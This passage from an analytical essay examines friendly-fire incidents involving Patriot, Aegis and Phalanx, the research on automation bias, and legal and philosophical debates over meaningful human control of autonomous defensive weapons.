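Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, avoided the same mistake that night. Its officers saw the icon for the squadron commander's jet change from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the officers had orders to launch, but waited, examined the flight data and held fire. Alpha was further to the rear and had more time than Echo. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer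 trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed those tracks were also friendly aircraft.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight certain interceptions and one probable one, and none of the missiles did any damage. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With so few missiles among so many flights, a large share of the missile alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false.

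Suppose that the system misreads one sortie in 10,000 as a missile and recognises 99% of real missiles:

false alarms = 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

true alarms = 9 × 0.99 = 8.9

Friendly aircraft would then cause about four of every 13 alarms, although the system misidentified almost none of the flights. That share depends heavily on the error rate and the number of missiles, as the table shows. Each row assumes 41,000 friendly sorties.

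| Missiles | Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 82% |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 32% |
| 9 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 4% |
| 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 891 | 0.5% |

The case with 900 missiles resembles the heavy attack for which the Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic protocol would be needed. A crew facing that attack could trust almost every alarm. Over Iraq, nearly a third of the same system's missile alarms would be false, even though its error rate was the same.

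A standard of one misreading in 10,000 sorties also requires a lower error rate per observation, because many radars could observe the same flight. There were about 60 batteries, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Four false alarms in two million observations would be one mistake in 500,000.

Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of which (18%) were fratricides, a rate within the range of these examples. The record for anti-radiation missiles alone is worse, because the only target an American battery engaged as one was the Tornado. Of the other ten targets, nine were real ballistic missiles and one was the F/A-18, which the system had labelled a ballistic missile.

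These figures include only shots, and there were many more alarms. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, and nine real missiles, about 96% of the missiles on the screens would have been false. The batteries fired at almost none of the false tracks, which is some evidence that human supervision worked, although it did not always come from the crew. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs's team watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, throw open a door and shout at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

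A crew can be justified in firing even with a one-in-three chance that the target is friendly. Commanders expected chemical warheads, and a missile that got through could have killed far more people than were aboard one jet. But those odds make it worth taking a few seconds to check the target's speed, and worth training every crew to do so.

IFF should have greatly reduced the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. If a separate check had caught nine in ten misread aircraft, the friendly share in the main example would have fallen from 32% to 4%. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault that many exercises had revealed. The check also wasn't separate, because Patriot had already counted the missing reply when classifying the aircraft. A dead transponder therefore made an aircraft more likely to be classified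 as a missile, and also ensured that it would fail the IFF check meant to clear it.

### Crews, training or design

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper on the problems of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively, preparing crews poorly, and not recognising that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. A supervisor has to stay alert through hours when nothing happens, then understand a situation and intervene within a minute. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this and doubts anyone knows how to train them for it adequately.

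Crews' training was short and relied on what the Army's own board called "rote drills". They learned procedures for expected attacks but had little practice with cases where the computer was wrong. Hawley thinks a requirement for human control can come to mean little more than a "warm body" at the console. A system with a poorly trained crew is then fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

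In *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) traces the cause to a much earlier stage, when the Pentagon bought Patriot's software. He argues that it used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. The Army fielded one early Patriot interface even though it was so sensitive, Hawley told Ding, that an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. Ding also notes that operational testing before the war had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

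The two accounts overlap, since Ding relies on Hawley's work and Hawley criticises the same buying process. They differ over how much a better crew could have helped. Hawley makes expertise one of his main requirements for using such systems safely. Ding thinks more experienced operators could not have reduced the danger much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer.

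For the Tornado, Ding's claim is hard to reconcile with the British inquiry, which found that waiting would probably have corrected the label. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited for more of the minute it had. Alpha Battery's restraint is also evidence against his claim, though the account of it comes from unnamed sources and Alpha had more time than Echo. His argument is stronger for the F/A-18. Echo's crew had only seconds, the other reports supported the false label, and the system turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. More training could have reminded the officer that the first order would lead to the second, but a better design would have required a separate decision to shoot.

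A simulation presented in 1995 had also pointed to a simple remedy, according to UPI. Friendly aircraft that strayed from their planned routes did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. When Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide fell by 86% and no additional enemy aircraft got through. This delay is better suited to engaging aircraft than missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them and had about 60 seconds in total.

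Responsibility also remained disputed. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004 the military announced that it would not discipline anyone. Raytheon's spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the main shortcomings went beyond Patriot, referring to the Defense Science Board's criticism of IFF and of the poor data links between air-defence systems. The Defense Science Board had also criticised Patriot's own software, displays and operating protocol.

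### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, began requiring the batteries to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction could have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

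Other changes aimed to give crews better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command centres and software to identify and match tracks more reliably. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described in its fiscal 2018 review a later version of Patriot intended to improve identification and use Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

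Training changed less. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before becoming truly proficient, and that crews kept making similar mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control, and Army doctrine now provides it for some targets. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce fratricide. They can choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. But in 2003 the computer labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and three people in the two jets were killed even though soldiers were formally in charge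 of the weapon. With the same labels today, the rules would allow automatic fire on both jets. The manual-mode rule can protect people in aircraft only if the system identifies the aircraft correctly.

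## Whether a human supervisor can stop a wrong engagement

The rule that keeps Patriot in manual mode against aircraft assumes that a person with the last word will stop a wrong shot. To do that, a supervisor needs enough time, has to notice that the target is wrong, and then has to use the veto. If any of these fails, the weapon fires. The chances therefore multiply:

chance of stopping a wrong shot = chance that there is enough time × chance that the supervisor notices the error × chance that the supervisor then acts

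Suppose that a supervisor has enough time to intervene in 80% of wrong engagements, notices the error in 30% of those, and acts on 90% of the errors noticed. The supervisor would then stop only about 22% of wrong engagements (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216), even with a working stop button.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that noticing more errors would help most. A supervisor who noticed every error would raise the chance of stopping a wrong engagement to 72%. Unlimited time would raise it to 27% if the supervisor noticed no more errors than before, and a supervisor who never hesitated would raise it to 24%. In practice the steps affect each other, because a hurried person also notices less.

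A supervisor will sometimes veto correct shots too. The table shows what happens in 1,000 engagements if the supervisor stops 21.6% of wrong shots and vetoes 1% of correct ones.

| Share of shots that are wrong | Wrong shots stopped | Correct shots vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 9 |
| 30% | 65 | 7 |

If 1% of the shots are wrong, the supervisor lets through between four and five real threats for every friendly aircraft saved. That does more harm than good if each threat is a missile heading for a crowded ship with no other defence. If 30% are wrong, which is close to the share of false missile alarms in the Iraq example, the supervisor saves about nine aircraft for every threat let through. Whether a supervisor with the same skills helps or does harm can therefore change from one battle to another, depending on the share of shots that are wrong.

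Requiring approval also delays firing while the system waits for the person, whereas a veto need not cause any delay. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a missile, independently of the others. Two shots both miss 4% of the time and one shot misses 20% of the time, so a review that uses up the time for a second shot makes the missile five times as likely to hit the ship.

A veto also cannot help when the system fails to shoot. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery did not intercept an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that the software's timing lost precision when the computer ran for long periods without a restart. Technical specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but had not treated it as urgent.

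### How often people notice a machine's error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Two 2025 experiments tested it on professionals working with AI. Both were in medicine, where researchers can recruit experts and know the right answers.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs. Their overall performance improved with the AI, but they also showed a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, because the hurried experts relied more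 heavily on the bad advice and performed worse.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the group with sound advice and 73% in the group with errors. The doctors had more than ten minutes per case and had learned that chatbots make mistakes, so the result isn't explained by haste or unawareness of chatbot errors.

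A pathologist can judge the tissue image on the screen without the AI, but an air-defence operator may have only a symbol and a few numbers. The closest laboratory match to the operator's position is *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), which reports two simulated drone-warfare experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and they had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their decision.

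The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about half. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was deliberately hard. They also had good reason to defer, since their memories were hazy, the robot seemed confident, and nobody had told them that its advice was worthless. An operator with limited radar data and a usually reliable computer has similar reason to defer.

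Earlier research on cockpits gave similar numbers. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it 65% of the time, although they had other instruments they knew were fully reliable.

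Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with machines, drew on this experiment in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), a review of existing evidence. She argues that people stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. She concludes that designers should avoid high levels of automation in fast-changing military settings where the computer can be wrong, and keep operators actively involved in the decision. This is difficult in missile defence because active involvement is hardest in the settings with the least time.

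Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed several decades of such work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that automation bias affects experts and novices, working alone or in teams, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. They argue that it occurs because people with several jobs check a reliable machine less often and turn their attention to the jobs that need it more.

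In one experiment behind the review, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were also supposed to catch the system's mistakes. They caught about 33% when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. A defensive weapon that almost never errs is therefore hard to supervise, because its operators rarely see it fail.

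Knowledge of AI may also matter. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that the researchers attributed to a human analyst or to an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The large sample makes this good evidence about the public, but it is weaker evidence about a watch team, whose members have trained together for months on one system and would face punishment for a wrong decision.

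In several of these experiments, people resisted a machine's wrong answer about a third of the time, so the 30% in the illustrative case is plausible for a busy supervisor with weak evidence. The pathologists did much better, but they were experts, had formed a view before seeing the machine's answer, and were looking at the tissue itself.

### Why a second look at the same screen adds little

If a computer labels a track "missile" and the operator sees only that label, the operator cannot tell whether it is right. An operator who vetoes one alarm in five to be careful will stop a fifth of the wrong shots and a fifth of the correct ones. A second operator with the same display could not tell either, but their agreement may make both more confident.

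To do better than chance, the supervisor needs information that differs between real missiles and false alarms. This could be the track's raw speed and altitude, a flight schedule, a radio call to the pilot, or another ship's radar data. The information helps most when its source does not share the first sensor's faults.

A false alarm in 1979 shows that human supervision can work well if there is time. American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data got into the live system. *Machine Failing* describes how the United States began measures to retaliate. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no launches, and called off the alert. They had several minutes and an independent set of sensors, neither of which is available to a sailor supervising a close-in gun.

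### A crew that misread correct data

Better information is not enough if the crew misreads it. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which recovered the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily at about 380 knots and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Others then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. An officer said that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain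 acknowledged him, but nobody followed up.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. Commander David Carlson, watching the same aircraft from the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged it to be no threat. The available information was therefore enough for at least one commanding officer to judge the aircraft correctly.

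People, not automation, chose this target, and they gave their computer's readings less weight than their expectations. An automatic check that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude could have warned Rogers of the contradiction. This case is the best historical argument that human judgment adds its own errors and that machines should sometimes be used to check it.

The design of the displays also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, which appeared on a smaller readout. No display showed directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings. *Machine Failing* extends its argument about Patriot's software to this case, and cites an estimate from military aviation that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. By that reasoning, design decisions made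 years earlier largely determine a supervisor's chance of noticing an error.

### The Phalanx accidents

Crews had hardly any time to use a veto in the Phalanx gun's accidents. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, which was in automatic target-acquisition mode, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, according to the Pentagon's later review of exposure to depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's ammunition. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

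Even if a quick-reacting sailor had seen the gun start shooting at the wrong target and stopped it within a second, it would already have fired 75 rounds, and Missouri could still have taken the four hits. The decision that mattered was the crew's earlier one to leave the gun on automatic with a friendly battleship in its field of fire.

A different error caused the loss of an American A-6 attack aircraft in June 1996. The aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. The gun could not distinguish the aircraft from the target behind it, so an officer on the Yūgiri was responsible for holding fire until the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage. Investigators found that the officer had given the order to fire too early.

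Both accidents fit the definition of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. A rule about where friendly ships and aircraft must be before anyone enables the gun would have helped in both cases, but a better stop button would not have made much difference.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

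According to American Homefront Project (2025), Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis and coordinated air defence for the whole carrier group. The crew had misclassified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The mistake was easy to make that night because Houthi forces had answered an American air strike with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and people aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

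Almost every independent source of information had failed or was weak. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the cruiser's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so they had no reason to distrust the lack of a friendly reply.

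Even so, the Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Published accounts of the investigation do not specify which mode Aegis was in, but they describe the captain deciding to engage. This was therefore a failure of human judgment to which faulty equipment contributed, rather than a known case of a system firing on its own.

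At 23:25 GMT, the carrier group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop, according to TWZ. The two launches came about a minute apart, so a quick order after the first might have prevented the second.

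U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. The cruiser had sailed with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Forceful backup means that a junior sailor who sees an error keeps speaking up until somebody responds. If a watch team acts on half the errors it notices, and the other illustrative figures stay the same, the chance of stopping a wrong shot falls from 22% to 12%.

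*Machine Failing* explains that scholars of accidents disagree about how far training can fix this. High reliability theorists point to organisations such as the Navy's nuclear submarine force, which run dangerous machinery safely by deferring to experts and learning from failures. Normal accidents theorists argue that fast, complex systems have contradictory requirements. Small faults spread so quickly that someone at the centre must be able to act at once, but only people close to the problem understand it well enough to act correctly. The Gettysburg incident fits the second theory well, because the pilots understood the problem first but had no way to stop the ship's missiles.

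The Navy then found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. Officers told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had begun 15 training initiatives. Repairing IFF should reduce the number of wrong labels and give the person with the veto a separate reason to doubt those that remain.

### The shootdowns over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. On 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses and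 did not identify a weapon or a cause. Official findings therefore do not establish what shot down the jets or how automated it was.

In early commentary on the incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) treats a Patriot battery as the likely cause and connects the event to the dispute over Anthropic's red lines. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* also describes air-defence operators who misread a crowded radar picture.

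Press reports based on unnamed officials contradict both. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the American jets soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) examines an unconfirmed video that shows the two types of aircraft close enough for the pilot to see what he was shooting at. The damage also looks more like that from a small heat-seeking missile than a large ground-launched one. The F/A-18 account is the best supported, although CENTCOM has declined to comment on it.

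If that is right, automation played a modest part. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the aircraft's radar locks on almost at once, points the missile at the target and shows a cue to shoot, but the missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. That would make the F/A-18's missile a semi-autonomous weapon, and a person would have approved all three shots. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the F/A-18 pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but the former pilot found even that hard to believe.

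Iranian pilots said on state television that their own raid on an American base had caused the confusion, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit. In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the misidentification still had not been fully explained publicly. Until it is, the Kuwait incident is poor evidence for either side of the argument about autonomous weapons.

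The same caution applies to an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the jet. CENTCOM has not named a weapon, and a full investigation is under way. The Pentagon now calls such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

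### The successful interceptions

Successes far outnumbered these errors. According to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation, described by Air Force Times, Houthi forces tried to attack American naval vessels more than 200 times between October 2023 and the end of 2024. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship in that period. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in January 2025 that ships in the Red Sea fighting had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 missiles of two other types, and 160 rounds from their main guns.

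Two of those roughly 220 missiles, or about 1%, were the ones that Gettysburg fired at friendly jets. That 1% counts only the errors that people failed to stop, so it is not the system's error rate and, taken with the first row of the table, does not show that human review does more harm than good. The two wrong shots that got through would have come from fewer than three if crews stopped 22% of wrong shots, or from about twenty if they stopped 90%. The public record contains the missiles that ships fired but almost nothing about those that sailors held back.

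The Navy has also said little about which mode its systems were in. The captain of USS Mason described making the decision himself, but the mode of USS Gravely's Phalanx is still not public. The Red Sea record is strong evidence that American ships can defend themselves against missiles and drones, but it cannot show whether they did so because people reviewed the shots or because the systems needed little human help.

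### Whether review prevents errors or adds them

People who favour human review can point to Alpha Battery's officers in Iraq, who held fire, and to the officers who stopped the 1979 alert. In both cases the officers had a source of information other than the alarm, and enough time to consult it.

The opposing case rests on Vincennes, the Yūgiri and perhaps Kuwait, where people chose the wrong target or fired at the wrong moment. It also rests on delay, which was the problem with the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. If human review always comes too late, it protects friendly aircraft only by disabling the defence.

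Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different engagements in mind. A supervisor who has a minute, a working IFF set and a separate radar track can catch errors that the computer cannot. A supervisor who has three seconds and only the computer's label for the target will mostly approve whatever the computer proposes, and will occasionally block a correct shot. Requiring "a human on the loop" in both cases would give them the same legal standing, though supervision offers much protection only in the first.

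Armed forces could measure the difference in exercises instead of assuming it. Trainers can feed false tracks into a system and count how many the crew stops and how many real threats it vetoes by mistake. If they planted 40 errors, a crew as weak as the one in the illustrative case would stop about nine, while a crew that caught half would stop about 20, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The trainers would have to plant the errors without warning and among long stretches of correct alarms, because the volunteers in the 1993 study caught most failures when they had learned to expect them but only a third when they had not.

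## How far human control can be exercised before an attack begins

When an attack leaves a supervisor only seconds to respond, a person can still control the weapon by setting its limits minutes or hours beforehand. These limits cover what the weapon may shoot at, where, for how long, in which mode and how it can be stopped. The weapon then fires within them without further approval. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats disagree about whether a decision made that early is enough.

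### A captain's order

Suppose the captain of a destroyer learns that missile crews on a coast to the east are preparing to launch. The captain switches the ship's gun to automatic under the following limits.

| Limit | In this order | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Objects closing at more than 200 m/s | Slow drones still need a person's approval |
| Sector | 60 degrees, facing the coast | No automatic fire at missiles from elsewhere |
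| Duration | 20 minutes | The captain must renew the order if the attack comes late |
| Number of engagements | Four | A fifth missile needs a person's approval |
| Means of stopping | A sailor with a stop button | One sailor can do nothing else |

If six friendly aircraft an hour come within the gun's range, equally from all directions, a gun left on automatic all day in every direction would have 144 of them within range. Under the captain's order, the expected number is 6 × 1/3 × 1/6, or about 0.33. If one aircraft in ten also flies at the ship fast enough to match the target type, an order like this would expose a friendly aircraft to attack about once every 30 times it is given, compared with about 14 aircraft a day if the gun had no such limits.

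How well the narrow sector protects against missiles depends on how accurately intelligence predicts their direction. If missiles were equally likely to come from any direction, five in six would arrive outside it, where the gun is not allowed to fire on its own.

The duration determines how much the captain needs to know about the surrounding airspace. To be sure that no friendly aircraft will enter the sector, the captain must know about every flight within

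distance = gun range + aircraft speed × duration of the order

If a gun reaches 3 kilometres, a jet flying at 250 metres a second could come into range from up to 303 kilometres away during a twenty-minute order, and from up to 33 kilometres away during a two-minute one.

### Theories of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted such control over each attack and set three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area and why the system has proposed a particular target. A person must actively start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

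The captain's order meets the second requirement only if the whole twenty minutes count as one attack. If each burst is a separate attack, no human starts the second or third. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. Because the definition includes defence, defenders have no general exemption from the rules on attacks.

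Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, started from existing weapons in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They did not want a standard that ordinary guided weapons would fail. They argued that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the use is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that control is effective in practice.

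None of these requirements calls for a person to approve each shot, so the captain's order can meet them. The Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 would not meet them, because its crews were poorly trained and, according to John Hawley, the officer in charge gave the order without realising that it would release missiles.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a fuller account of control, based on two conditions. They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for actions that come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

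The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them morally responsible for its effects.

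The gun should track the captain's two main reasons for firing or holding fire: to stop missiles and to spare friendly aircraft. A gun that relies on course and speed responds to the first, because it ignores a missile that is heading elsewhere, but it does not respond to the second. It fires at a friendly jet flying straight at the ship at 250 metres a second, even though the captain has an excellent reason not to shoot.

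The limits in the order can make up for this by keeping friendly jets out of the sector. The ship as a whole (captain, crew and gun) then tracks both reasons, even though the gun tracks only one. But this works only while the captain's information about the airspace is correct.

Tracing requires that someone involved in designing or using the weapon understand its likely effects. A captain who knows that the gun cannot recognise friendly aircraft, and who has seen how it performs in tests, satisfies the condition. If a machine-learning model classified the targets and even its engineers could not predict its mistakes, there might be nobody with that understanding. Tracing would then fail, even though the log would show who had given the order.

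The two conditions explain why pressing a button is not enough for control. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado pressed the button without knowing how often the computer's labels were wrong. The theory is less helpful as a rule for judging weapons, because every weapon sometimes fails to track its user's reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no error rate at which control stops being meaningful.

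### The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed specific limits for controlling autonomous weapons in advance. It asked states to ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

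The ICRC based these limits partly on how armed forces already use defensive systems on ships and vehicles, so the captain's order fits them well. The proposed ban on targeting people would not cover automatic fire at missiles. The case of a crewed aircraft is less clear, but the aircraft would presumably count as an object, because the ban depends on what the weapon targets.

The ICRC repeated the argument at UN talks in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. The delegate asked states to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". That category includes an anti-ship missile but not a civilian boat that the enemy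 uses to carry weapons, which becomes a military objective only through its use and may no longer be one by the time an autonomous weapon fires.

Human Rights Watch has been warier of defensive systems. In *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it treated guns like the Phalanx as a step towards full autonomy. It accepted that these guns seem less dangerous to civilians because they stay in place and destroy munitions, but doubted that a person with seconds to decide can supervise them effectively.

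Human Rights Watch's current demand does not name them. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control", and treats the exact term as less important than the idea. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked states to keep two safeguards in the UN text: that only a human can change a system's targets and mission limits, and that someone can deactivate it. The captain's gun has both, so the ban would probably not cover it. A gun that nobody could switch off would be much harder to justify.

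### The American preference for "judgment"

The United States requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", under Directive 3000.09, and has avoided "meaningful human control" as a standard. American officials explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon. They added that close manual control does not guarantee good judgment, and that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) statement argued that using the opportunities new technology offers can matter as much as minimising its risks.

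At the September 2026 talks, the American delegate named three measures that the law always requires for an attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. The delegate qualified the ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon with "to the extent feasible", because this is not always possible.

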